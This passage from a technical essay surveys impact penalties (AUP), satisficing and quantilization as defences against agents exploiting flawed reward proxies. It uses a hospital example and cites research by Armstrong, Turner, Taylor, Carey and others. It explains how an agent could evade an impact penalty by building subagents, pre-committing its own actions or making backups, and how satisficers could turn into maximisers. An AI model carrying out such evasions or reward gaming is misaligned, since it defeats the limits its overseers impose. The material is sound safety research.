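Overman and Bayati later kept the form of AUP but replaced attainable utilities with scores from several overseers. They tested the method on text adventure games in which human annotators had marked unethical choices. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the agent earned about as much reward as before. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2%, but the agent's reward fell from 54 to 39.5, not far above the 35 it earned by always taking the safest option.

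Their analysis also shows that a loophole would exist if the overseers scored some harmful action the same as the safe fallback. Suppose harmful actions are worth at most B points more to the agent than the fallback, and the overseers' scores for every harmful action differ from their scores for the fallback by at least κ in total. A penalty weight of B/κ is then enough to rule out harm. With B = 5 and κ = 0.5, the weight is 10. In the loophole case, κ is zero and no weight is enough. The games did not test whether an agent would look for such actions, because the method chose among about five options that the game supplied and did not train the agent against the penalty.

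*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses imagined values for different states, as AUP does, but penalises only negative effects. It therefore discourages useful changes less than AUP does, but it also lacks the part of AUP meant to restrain gains in power.

Other experiments penalise a specific harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that ask one another for favours, some of which would damage an absent team's work. Penalising these harmful favours cut the share of trap requests that ended in harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. Part of this improvement came from helping less, since agents granted 70.5% of favours overall instead of 77.5%. The success rate of the agents asking for help also fell by seven percentage points. Feedback that identified the exact code responsible for a failed test seemed more promising, because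 agents could keep granting favours and choose safer ways to do so.

It is also unclear how far caution learned from particular examples generalizes. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, small language models learned to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions such as deleting an event. Extra training against verified bad actions gave no improvement over training on good examples alone, and the caution carried over only partly to tools the models had not seen. A general impact measure is supposed to solve this problem, but none of these experiments trained a language model against one. Whether a capable agent would find a way around AUP is still mainly a matter of argument rather than experiment.

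### How a second robot escapes the penalty

Stuart Armstrong made the most serious argument in 2020, in a series of forum posts about subagents, which are agents that another agent builds. In an *Appendix* to the series, Armstrong imagines a robot that earns a reward once any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. A robot that reaches one of the teleporters in alcoves along the corridor can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers give the robot one auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

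The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three. With a discount of 0.9, its attainable utility for that goal is 0.9³, or 0.729. This value would rise to 0.81 one square closer and fall to about 0.656 one square further away. If λ is large, the penalty so far works as intended, and the robot avoids both changes by zigzagging along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

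Now suppose there are spare parts nearby, and the robot uses them to build a second robot beside itself. The first robot's quickest way to the red button is still two moves and a jump, so its attainable utility stays at 0.729 and it incurs no penalty for the work. The second robot then walks to the teleporter, becomes powerful and jumps to the blue button. Meanwhile the first robot does nothing, which is never penalized under the stepwise inaction baseline. This plan beats walking to the blue button if the walk would take at least three turns longer than building the helper. This is almost literally a nearest unblocked strategy, since the penalty stops one robot from using the teleporter and a nearly identical robot uses it instead.

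*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* applies the same idea to different versions of the penalty. If the penalty measures changes in what an agent can do only one turn ahead, the agent can avoid it by programming a powerful subagent to stay still for two turns and then do as it likes. The subagent can't help or hinder anyone until after the period the penalty covers, so switching it on isn't penalized.

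Rollouts cover more future turns, so the subagent needs a cleverer program. Suppose the penalty is calculated by simulating the builder following some policy π<sub>0</sub> for many turns. The builder programs the subagent to preserve the builder's abilities as long as the builder follows π<sub>0</sub>, and to do as it likes otherwise. The simulated future looks harmless, but the builder actually does nothing, which differs from π<sub>0</sub>, so the subagent no longer has to preserve the builder's abilities.

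This trick fails if π<sub>0</sub> is inaction, as it usually is, because the real and imagined futures are then the same. Once the subagent exists, the penalty behaves like one with an inaction baseline, which the builder can still partly escape.

| Version of the penalty | What the subagent can do |
|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Anything, after two idle turns |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts of some other policy | Anything, once the builder departs from that policy |
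| Inaction baseline, gains penalised | Become powerful, but not achieve the auxiliary goal itself |
| Inaction baseline, losses penalised | Help the builder, but only if the builder keeps its own abilities |

In the third case, a subagent can stand right next to the red button, because this doesn't change how quickly its builder could get there. But it can't press the button. If it came close to doing so, the builder could achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting, so the builder's attainable utility would rise. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule for the subagent, which may not change something, whereas the builder may not even increase its ability to change it. The builder must also give up control of the subagent, because the abilities of a subagent that obeyed orders would count as the builder's own.

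A penalty on losses is harder to escape. If the builder gives its only pair of legs to the subagent, the builder can no longer reach the red button and is penalised for the loss, unless the subagent will carry out its orders. AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the builder needs a subagent that obeys just enough to offset the loss without producing a gain. Armstrong compares this to someone who must keep little cash in their pocket but always be able to get more, and who therefore carries a bank card.

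Naiff and Goel say the loophole exists because AUP and relative reachability both measure what one particular agent can do. Armstrong thought the loophole damaged AUP much more than relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to stop an agent from losing options, and it still does so when the agent can build subagents. AUP is also meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and subagents mostly let the agent avoid that restriction.

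The argument also works without a second robot, because a penalty based on what an agent could do in future gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future actions. In one of Armstrong's examples, the short corridor to the blue button passes too close to the red button. If the robot first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take that corridor without ever becoming more able to reach the red button.

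Armstrong designed these worlds to make the trick easy, and they don't require a trained agent to discover it. With many auxiliary goals, a subagent would have to hold many abilities steady at once. Armstrong expected a capable agent to manage this, since a person had already worked out how to do it in simple cases, and the plan only has to reduce the penalty below that of the alternatives, not to zero. That seems reasonable for the very capable systems AUP was meant for, but it is little help in predicting when a weaker system would find the plan.

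In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish subagents from people. Removing the comparison with inaction would close the loophole but give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The reader thought a robust measure would need detailed information about its environment, including who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a red herring. The SafeLife results support his point about scaling, but SafeLife contains no other agents that an agent could delegate its work to.

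### Two AIs that each count as harmless

Armstrong's pair of AIs, each ready to take over if the other stops, produces a similar result without either AI changing its abilities. Suppose a hospital ward will close with probability 0.99 if both AIs are running, 0.98 if only one is, and 0.02 if neither is. Each AI changes the probability by 0.01 compared with its own inaction, but together they change it by 0.97.

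Yudkowsky pointed out that a single AI might create this situation by building a backup of itself during one task. The backup seems to add no impact, because the two systems together do what the first would have done alone. When the next task begins, each can treat its own actions as making no difference because the other exists. Designers could require the AI to count the effects of its present actions on later tasks. But an AI that tried to reduce its impact across all its tasks might take control of the weather now so that its later actions disturbed the weather less, or persuade its programmers to give it less ambitious work.

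The two loopholes need different remedies. Measuring the joint effect of both AIs would expose the backup, provided the designers knew which systems to group together. Under AUP, counting a subagent's effects as its builder's would not be enough, because AUP measures abilities and would still leave out the subagent's. Armstrong doubted that designers could define a subagent in advance. A subagent could be as simple as a boulder the builder sets rolling toward the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued another goal.

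### Turner's repairs and later doubts

Turner accepted that subagents exposed a real fault and called it the main open problem in impact measurement. The agent could make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power. Turner believed this was a fault in the design and did not show that the whole idea was mistaken. Earlier objections that were expected to doom AUP had turned out to have solutions.

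Turner's main repair was to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. An agent seeks power because power helps with its task. If the penalty measured its ability to achieve some other goal, such as staying switched on, the agent could build a machine that limits that ability but leaves it free to pursue the task. If the penalty measures its ability to do the task itself, the agent cannot become better at the task without incurring the penalty.

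Turner also stopped penalising the reward an action earns at once, so that the agent could do its job, and stopped penalising losses. Let V(s) be the most task reward the agent could collect from state s, let V<sub>a</sub> be the expected value of V after action a, and let V<sub>∅</sub> be its expected value after the null action. The new penalty is

λ × max(V<sub>a</sub> − V<sub>∅</sub>, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

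The denominator is how much the agent loses by waiting one step. It replaces the old scaling term, which grew with the agent's power and so gave stronger agents a smaller penalty.

Suppose the hospital agent could collect 10 points in future after doing nothing, 10.5 after an honest action that also earns 1 point at once, and 15 after taking over the budget, which earns nothing at first. With a discount of 0.9, the three choices are worth 9, 10.45 and 13.5 points, so doing nothing is worth 13.5 − 9 = 4.5 points less than the best choice. The penalty is 0.5λ/4.5, or about 0.11λ, for the honest action and 5λ/4.5, or about 1.11λ, for the takeover. At λ = 1, the agent scores 0.89 for the honest action and −1.11 for the takeover. In the off-switch gridworld, Turner found that the new penalty kept the agent from disabling the switch whenever λ was above 0.125.

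Armstrong replied with another subagent, based on an idea from a forum member called Ofer. The subagent takes a set number of turns to build. If the builder finishes on time, the subagent spends its first turn holding the builder still and then pursues the task. If the builder pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts on the task immediately. Work on the task begins at the same moment either way, so continuing to build never makes the agent more able to do its task than pausing would. The penalty stays at zero, and afterwards the builder does nothing.

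Turner basically agreed that an agent could defeat AUP if it could place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. The history so far looks like the series of patches Yudkowsky described, since the new formula blocked the first subagent but not a similar one with a more careful timetable. Turner conceded that the problem's survival through so many repairs was some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder than the others.

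A later approach ranks an agent's objectives to stop a large task reward from outweighing the impact penalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything, and compares what the agent believes before and after it acts. Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that no task reward within the permitted range can justify breaking a safety objective.

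Nayebi also extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, which makes the work relevant to Armstrong's problem. The result is mathematical rather than experimental, and it allows for small errors in the learned objectives. However, the single-step bound assumes that the learned objective is close to the correct one for every possible history, and a loophole is a history for which it isn't. Nayebi accepts that the approach shifts the risk of reward hacking onto the quality of data and evaluation.

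Turner later thought there was a decent chance that no simple, airtight version of AUP exists, and was not especially excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI even if one did. Companies under competitive pressure might weaken the penalty to get more useful work from their systems. If many groups could build powerful AI and none could align it, the first to set λ too low or omit the penalty could cause a disaster. Limiting each system separately might also do little to prevent a gradual loss of human control to which many systems contribute. Turner, who has since rejected the assumption that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, came to value the research mostly for clarifying what power is and why agents might seek it.

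## Satisficing and quantilization: stopping short of the best plan

Impact penalties leave an agent's search as strong as before, and that search can exploit whatever the penalty fails to measure. The other general remedy is to weaken the search. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) calls this mild optimization. A mild optimizer pursues its goal well enough, with plans that are clever enough, without searching for the best possible plan.

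Giving an agent a small goal does not make it mild. Suppose an agent earns 1 point if at least one car is pink at the end of the day and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing extra, but the agent can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because the paint might peel or its camera might be faulty. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance, so the agent guards the car, tests the camera and paints spare cars for as long as any of this raises the probability of success. If turning every object within reach into a pink car adds a billionth to that probability, that is the best plan. Taylor and colleagues describe an AI that has to make only 1,000 paperclips and uses all its resources to make certain that it made them. Christiano's cap on the task score limited an agent only because an impact penalty could outweigh the capped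 score.

### Any plan above the threshold

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building AI systems this way, borrowing the idea from the economist Herbert Simon. A car-painting satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can apply an ordinary coat of paint and stop.

A satisficer can choose any plan that clears its threshold, including an extreme one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, and that plan would pass. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. Satisficing works if the system considers easy plans before extreme ones, but its definition doesn't guarantee that order.

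In the hospital example, four plans pass a threshold of 70 points: buying sterilisers, closing the ward, recoding infections and hiring the contractor who hides cases. If the agent considers the most ordinary plans first, it buys sterilisers. If it picks one of the four at random, with equal probability, it has a three in four chance of choosing a loophole, and the expected true value is about −144. That is worse than the −100 from the maximiser, which always closes the ward. At a threshold of 80, no honest plan passes.

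Satisficing can also waste value. Arbital's entry *Other-izing* considers a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98. Following that plan 97% of the time and a worthless one 3% of the time would be just as acceptable, because the average value would still be just above 0.95.

### Building a maximiser to meet the threshold

A satisficer can usually meet its threshold by creating a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a maximiser of some score always expects to do at least as well by that score as a satisficer in the same position. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would work, rewriting itself as a maximiser would also work, and may be easier if it can edit its own code. If it can't, it could build a separate maximiser.

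A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its threshold. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. If she remains a satisficer, she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she becomes a maximiser, she will wait for the 10, so she expects 9.

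Others objected that a satisficer already sure of reaching its threshold has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it has no reason to remain a satisficer either, since both choices meet the threshold and something else must decide between them. This supports the conclusion that the definition of a satisficer allows the change, and requires it in cases like Sally's. It does not support Armstrong's broader conclusion that designers should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. How often a real system would make the change depends on how it comes up with plans.

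Some commenters wanted to build the threshold into the score by counting only the first nine paperclips. This rules out some absurd gambles. A satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10, although it would almost certainly get none. With the cap, the gamble is practically worthless. But an agent that maximises this bounded score will use everything it has to make sure of the ninth paperclip.

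Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximiser. Even if designers have shown that a system is mild now, they can't assume that it, or whatever it builds, will be mild later.

### Aiming at a target

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets a minimum score, so a maximal plan always passes if any plan does. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, which can exclude results that are too high as well as too low. One of their examples is to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. The agent has to bring its expected totals inside the set and gains nothing by going further.

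With a single measure, their algorithm works roughly as follows. The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach from each state. Any target between the two is achievable. At each step it picks an action freely. If that action would overshoot or undershoot the target, the agent picks a second action that errs in the other direction and chooses randomly between the two, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. It then sets a new target for the state it reaches and repeats. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils any achievable aspiration if its model of the world is correct, the world is finite and no state ever recurs.

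Suppose the hospital's target is a fall of exactly 65 points in the reported infection rate. The agent can improve hand-washing with probability 2/3 and buy sterilisers with probability 1/3, which gives an average fall of 65. Or it can close the ward with probability 0.65 and otherwise do nothing, which also averages 65. The first policy has an expected true value of 65, and the second has an expected true value of −65.

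A target therefore doesn't exclude loopholes, but it usually leaves the agent many acceptable policies, whereas maximising typically leaves one. Dima and colleagues propose using that freedom for safety. For example, the agent could avoid states from which it could make the future very unpredictable, or stay close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against having the agent minimise such criteria outright, since that would bring back the extreme search they want to avoid. Instead, it should draw actions at random, favouring the safer ones. They also consider randomness useful in itself, because a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

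The proof covers only the totals that the agent measures. Protection against unmeasured harm comes from the extra criteria, which Dima and colleagues describe as heuristic. Their reported experiments concern the computation needed to find a policy, not whether agents avoid loopholes. The designers also have to choose a target that honest plans can meet. No mixture of honest plans in the hospital averages more than 75 points, so a target of 80 would force the agent to use a loophole some of the time.

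### How a quantilizer chooses

Neither a threshold nor a target specifies which plans are normal. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added this information in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. Taylor's agent needs a base distribution, γ, which gives the probability of each plan under some trusted way of acting. For example, γ could give the probability that a person would choose each plan.

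A quantilizer with fraction q ranks plans by expected proxy score. Starting from the top, it adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q, then discards the rest. It draws one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If a plan straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability that fits within q counts. An agent could approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution, ranking them, and picking one at random from the best 1,000 × q.

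With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, the agent turns into a maximiser over the plans with nonzero base probability. It never chooses a plan whose base probability is zero, however well that plan scores.

MIRI describes quantilization as a way of making satisficing precise. If a satisficer in the hospital drew plans from the base distribution until one scored at least 75, it would behave exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.25, because such plans have a combined base probability of 0.25. But a satisficer's designers choose the threshold, and if they set it at 80, they restrict the agent to the top 2% of the distribution, perhaps without realising it. A quantilizer's designers choose the fraction instead, so they know how selective the agent is but have to accept whatever score it reaches.

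### The bound on harm

Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a. The plans it keeps have a combined base probability of q, so drawing from them multiplies each one's probability by at most 1/q, and the discarded plans have a probability of zero. For every plan,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm that the proxy score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

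Σ<sub>a</sub> P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ<sub>a</sub> γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of drawing a plan from the base distribution. So a quantilizer that selects from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that selects from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The proof doesn't require knowing which plans are costly or how costly they are.

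The quantilizer's guarantee requires the cost to be non-negative. Otherwise, some plans' hidden benefits could cancel others' hidden harms in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while losing the benefits.

### Quantilizing in the hospital

Closing the ward has a base probability of 0.015, recoding 0.004 and hiring the contractor 0.001. These three plans have the highest scores, so every quantilizer with q of at least 0.02 keeps all of them. At q = 0.25, the quantilizer also keeps all of the sterilisers' base probability of 0.23. Dividing by 0.25 gives the sterilisers a probability of 92%, closure 6%, recoding 1.6% and the contractor 0.4%. The expected true value is 69 − 6 − 0.8 − 2 = 60.2.

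| Fraction q | Chance of a harmful plan | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (base distribution) | 2% | 58.2 | 54.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2% | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 68.5 | 60.1 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 79.8 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 84.6 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 98.9 | −110 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | −100 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.25 does better than the ordinary manager and far better than the maximiser. It hires the contractor only once in 250 draws, whereas with the simple impact measure no penalty weight could make the agent prefer an honest plan to hiring the contractor. But it chooses a loophole four times as often as the manager does, so some pressure toward loopholes remains.

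The expected true value hardly changes between q = 0.9 and q = 0.25, because the gain from buying sterilisers more often almost exactly offsets the harm from choosing loopholes more often. Designers who could see the true values would probably choose 0.9, which mainly stops the agent from doing nothing. Designers cannot infer this from the proxy score, which keeps rising as q falls and is nearly perfect at q = 0.02, where only harmful plans remain. There the quantilizer does worse than the maximiser, because one time in twenty it hires the contractor instead of closing the ward or recoding.

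If a plan's hidden cost is its proxy score minus its true value, plans drawn from the base distribution have an average hidden cost of about 4.2 points. The quantilizer's average is 16.7 at q = 0.25 and 41.8 at q = 0.1. These are exactly 4 and 10 times the base average, the most the bound allows. The hospital is a worst case because every loophole scores higher than every honest plan. Where some loopholes score poorly, a quantilizer discards them, and its average hidden cost is below the bound.

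### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Suppose the designers require the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all the rules that meet this requirement.

If the whole cost falls on one plan a, the demand limits that plan's probability to γ(a)/q. The cost could fall on any plan, so every plan has such a limit. The agent gets the highest expected score by giving the top plan as much probability as its limit allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces the quantilizer's distribution. At q = 0.25, closure would get 6%, the contractor 0.4%, recoding 1.6% and the sterilisers the remaining 92%.

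The same result has an adversarial reading, which Taylor and colleagues mention as its justification. An adversary knows how the agent chooses and can attach hidden harm to any plans, as long as the average harm under the base distribution is at most k. The adversary does the most harm by putting all of it on the plan whose probability the agent has increased by the largest factor. If k is 4 points, an adversary facing the maximiser can attach 4/0.015, or about 267, points of harm to closing the ward, so the agent is sure of no more than 100 − 267 = −167 points. If managers chose the top plan only once in a million times, the harm could be 4 million points. Against a quantilizer with q = 0.25, the adversary can do at most 16 points of harm on average.

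The assumption that hidden costs are placed adversarially is more reasonable than it sounds, even though nobody is placing them in a hospital. A search for high scores favours overrated plans, so errors are concentrated among the plans it selects, much as if someone had put them there. The assumption is too pessimistic for tasks in which most high-scoring plans really are good. In those tasks, a quantilizer gives up performance to guard against harm that isn't there.

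### Choosing the fraction

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, shows that if hidden costs average at most k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. Designers can pick the q that maximizes this lower bound.

If the hospital's designers put k at 4 points, q = 0.25 gives the best guarantee of the three fractions, 60.9, compared with 60.3 at q = 0.9 and 39.8 at q = 0.1. If they put k at 5, q = 0.9 is better than q = 0.25, with a guarantee of 59.1 rather than 56.9. A small change in k can therefore change the best fraction a lot. Still, the designers need only one number about ordinary behaviour, which they could estimate by auditing past managers, whereas choosing a good weight for the impact penalty required the true value of every plan. An audit can miss rare harms, though. A review of 100 decisions would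 include no case of the contractor about nine times out of ten.

Carey expects k to be small because a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. The overlooked mistakes should therefore be rare in the base distribution.

Other rules do better under different assumptions. If no plan could have a hidden cost above 30 points, the agent could maximise and be sure of at least 70, more than any quantilizer guarantees with k at 4. Caution would then only reduce the score, because even the worst loophole would be tolerable. If hidden effects could be unlimited in either direction, only imitating the base distribution would guarantee anything. Quantilization suits the case in between, where a plan might turn out much worse than its score suggests but not much better.

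Carey also explains why penalising unusual plans doesn't give the same protection if the agent still chooses the single plan with the highest total. Suppose the agent adds λ times the natural logarithm of a plan's base probability to its proxy score, so that rarer plans lose more. At λ = 5, closing the ward scores 100 − 21 = 79 and buying sterilisers scores 75 − 7.3 = 67.7. The agent therefore closes the ward every time, about 67 times as often as a manager would. At λ = 10 it would buy the sterilisers, but another unusual plan with a high enough proxy score could still win. A quantilizer spreads its choice over many plans, so a single mistake in the score can't determine everything it does. This comparison doesn't carry over directly to language-model training, where penalties typically act on whole distributions of outputs.

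### Loopholes that nobody has named

Designers have to patch each loophole separately, whereas the quantilizer's bound applies to all of them at once. Summing the inequality P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q over any group of plans shows that the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose a plan from that group as the base distribution γ is. Suppose people who want to make others happy resort to drugging them, by any method, once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then does so at most once in ten thousand times. The number of drugging methods doesn't matter, because the bound applies to their total probability.

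The seventh hospital plan, delaying laboratory tests, got past all three bans. If a manager would choose this plan once in a thousand times, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would choose it at most once in 250 times, even with no bans and nobody aware of the trick. Better predictions of each plan's score can change the ranking, but they can't raise the probability of choosing any plan above the limit set by the base distribution and q.

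The bound also applies to the plan that undermined satisficing, which was to hand the task to a maximiser. A satisficer can do this because the maximiser will clear the threshold, but MIRI points out that maximising is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one manager in 100,000 would give an unrestricted optimiser control of the hospital, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do so with a probability of at most 1 in 25,000, however high the resulting score. In a similar example from MIRI, a system that has to reduce cancer rates could do so by spreading another fatal disease. The designers don't have to foresee this plan if it is already very unlikely under the base distribution.

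A base distribution is a graded version of the approved list that Yudkowsky recommended, and the protection depends on the quality of that distribution. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers. Designers need a distribution from which a random plan is safe, but a random plan from the top 1% is also likely to do the job. The hospital has such a distribution because managers already buy sterilisers 23% of the time. For a task that people almost never accomplish, q has to be very small for the agent to succeed, and the bound on harm grows as q shrinks.

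## How a quantilizer can still choose a loophole

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as its base distribution to choose a plan from any given group. If harmful plans are common in the base distribution, this limit still allows a great deal of harm.

### When people often use the loophole

Suppose a quarter of hospital managers would recode infections as something else, and the rest would buy sterilisers or improve hand-washing. Recoding scores highest, so it fills the top quarter of the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always falsifies the records. This is within the bound, because four times 25% is 100%. In general, a quantilizer always chooses a loophole if the loopholes outscore every honest plan and have a combined base probability of at least q. Lowering q makes no difference here. Raising it to 0.5 would reduce the rate of falsification to 50%, and even q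 = 1 would leave it at 25%.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, calculated how fast the protection declines as false rewards become more common. In their model, every state of the world shows the agent a reward between 0 and 1, and in a share c of the states that reward is wrong. The agent explores all the states, lists those that show at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, so that the list contains at least a share 1 − δ of all states. In the worst case, every corrupt state is on the list and is truly worth nothing. The agent can then still expect a true reward of at least

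δ × (1 − c/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, where c is the fraction of states that are corrupt. It guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √c)², which is 0.94 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.64 at 4%, and only 0.25 at 25%. An ordinary reward maximiser can get almost no true reward under the same conditions.

They also ran a test on a grid of 25 squares. One square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the others had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The softmax agent chooses actions at random but favours those it rates more highly. The last row gives the calculated reward for picking evenly at random from the goal squares and the false one.

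| Agent | One goal square | Two | Four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal squares, the quantilizers did about as well as if they had drawn evenly from the goal squares and the false one, but with one goal square and a higher threshold, they ended up on the false square far more often than an even draw would. The averages also don't show how much the runs varied. The agent settles on a single square, so even with four goal squares it would spend about one run in five on the false one.

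The result depends on what the agent draws from. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random nearly always reaches the corrupt state, while one that picks a state at random reaches it half the time. Drawing from high-scoring policies can also fail, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. If the hospital's designers gave equal weight to every plan they could think of, ten ways to falsify the records would together get ten times the weight of buying sterilisers. Weighting plans by how often managers choose them avoids this.

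As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose drawing only from policies that earn their rewards in different states from one another. They offer this only as a theoretical solution, because the agent would first have to evaluate every possible policy. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes quantilizers in general as more a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build.

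### Learning from people who cut corners

A base distribution learned from people includes their shortcuts, which is especially dangerous when those people already work under the same proxy score. Managers whose bonuses depend on the reported infection rate have had years to find ways of lowering it, so a quantilizer that learns from them starts with the loopholes they found. In the discussion beneath *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers a school that picks a teacher at random from those above some performance threshold. This works if the candidates can fake only a limited amount of performance, but there may be no such limit if all of them exploit the measure as far as they can.

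Designers also have to work with a model of human behaviour, which will contain errors. Suppose one manager in 100,000 would hire the contractor who hides cases, but the model puts the figure at one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 could then hire the contractor once in 250 draws, which is 400 times the human rate instead of four. A model that is accurate on average can still fail in this way, because the ranking removes low-scoring plans and leaves only the model's errors about high-scoring ones.

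Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on recordings of people playing three games. Each game had a flawed proxy score:

- In a driving game, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the true aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- In a walking game, the proxy was how far a figure leaned forward at the ankle, and the true score was how long and how far it walked.
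- In video pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true score deducted points for doing so.

The quantilizers learned to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores. Carey compared them with agents trained to maximise the proxy and with agents that imitated all the recordings. The maximisers exploited the flaw every time: the car stayed on a hill short of the finish, the figure leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximisers in all three games, but only one setting, q = 0.01 in the walking game, clearly beat the imitators. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators.

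The walking game suited the method because people who leaned forward more also tended to walk better, so the recordings with the best proxy scores also had good true scores. In theory, pinball should have suited it best, because it was the only one of the three games in which the hidden effects could only lower the true score. Carey points out that the theorems assume access to the full distribution, whereas the agents had a limited number of recordings and imitated them imperfectly. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games, which leaves an agent little to learn from. These tests are good evidence that staying close to human behaviour avoids some loopholes, but weaker evidence that selecting the top fraction adds much to imitation.

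### Ten ordinary decisions

Most agents make many decisions, and a quantilizer that treats each one separately can make an action up to 1/q times as likely every time. Suppose the hospital's agent rules on one borderline infection a month, and a quarter of managers would rule that such a case is not an infection. That ruling lowers the reported rate, so a quantilizer with q = 0.25 makes it every month. No single ruling looks suspicious, but a manager who judged each case independently would dismiss ten in a row only about once in a million times, while the agent is certain to do so. This is 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, times the base probability, which is the limit over ten steps.

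The agent could instead rank complete ten-month policies and draw one from the top quarter. The factor is then 4 for the whole period, so the agent would dismiss all ten cases at most once in about 260,000 draws. But this method selects less sharply. Suppose each of ten steps earns between 0 and 1 point, and the base distribution is spread evenly over that range. Imitation earns 5 points on average. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.25 earns 8.75, while quantilizing the whole sequence earns only about 6.2. To keep ten separate choices within an overall factor of 4, designers would have to set q at about 0.87 for each, discarding only the worst 13% of the agent's options.

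MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One solution Taylor considered is to assume that total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. Under that assumption, quantilizing each step separately multiplies expected total harm by at most 1/q. The assumption fails in the hospital case, because one generous ruling does little damage but ten in a row could conceal an outbreak.

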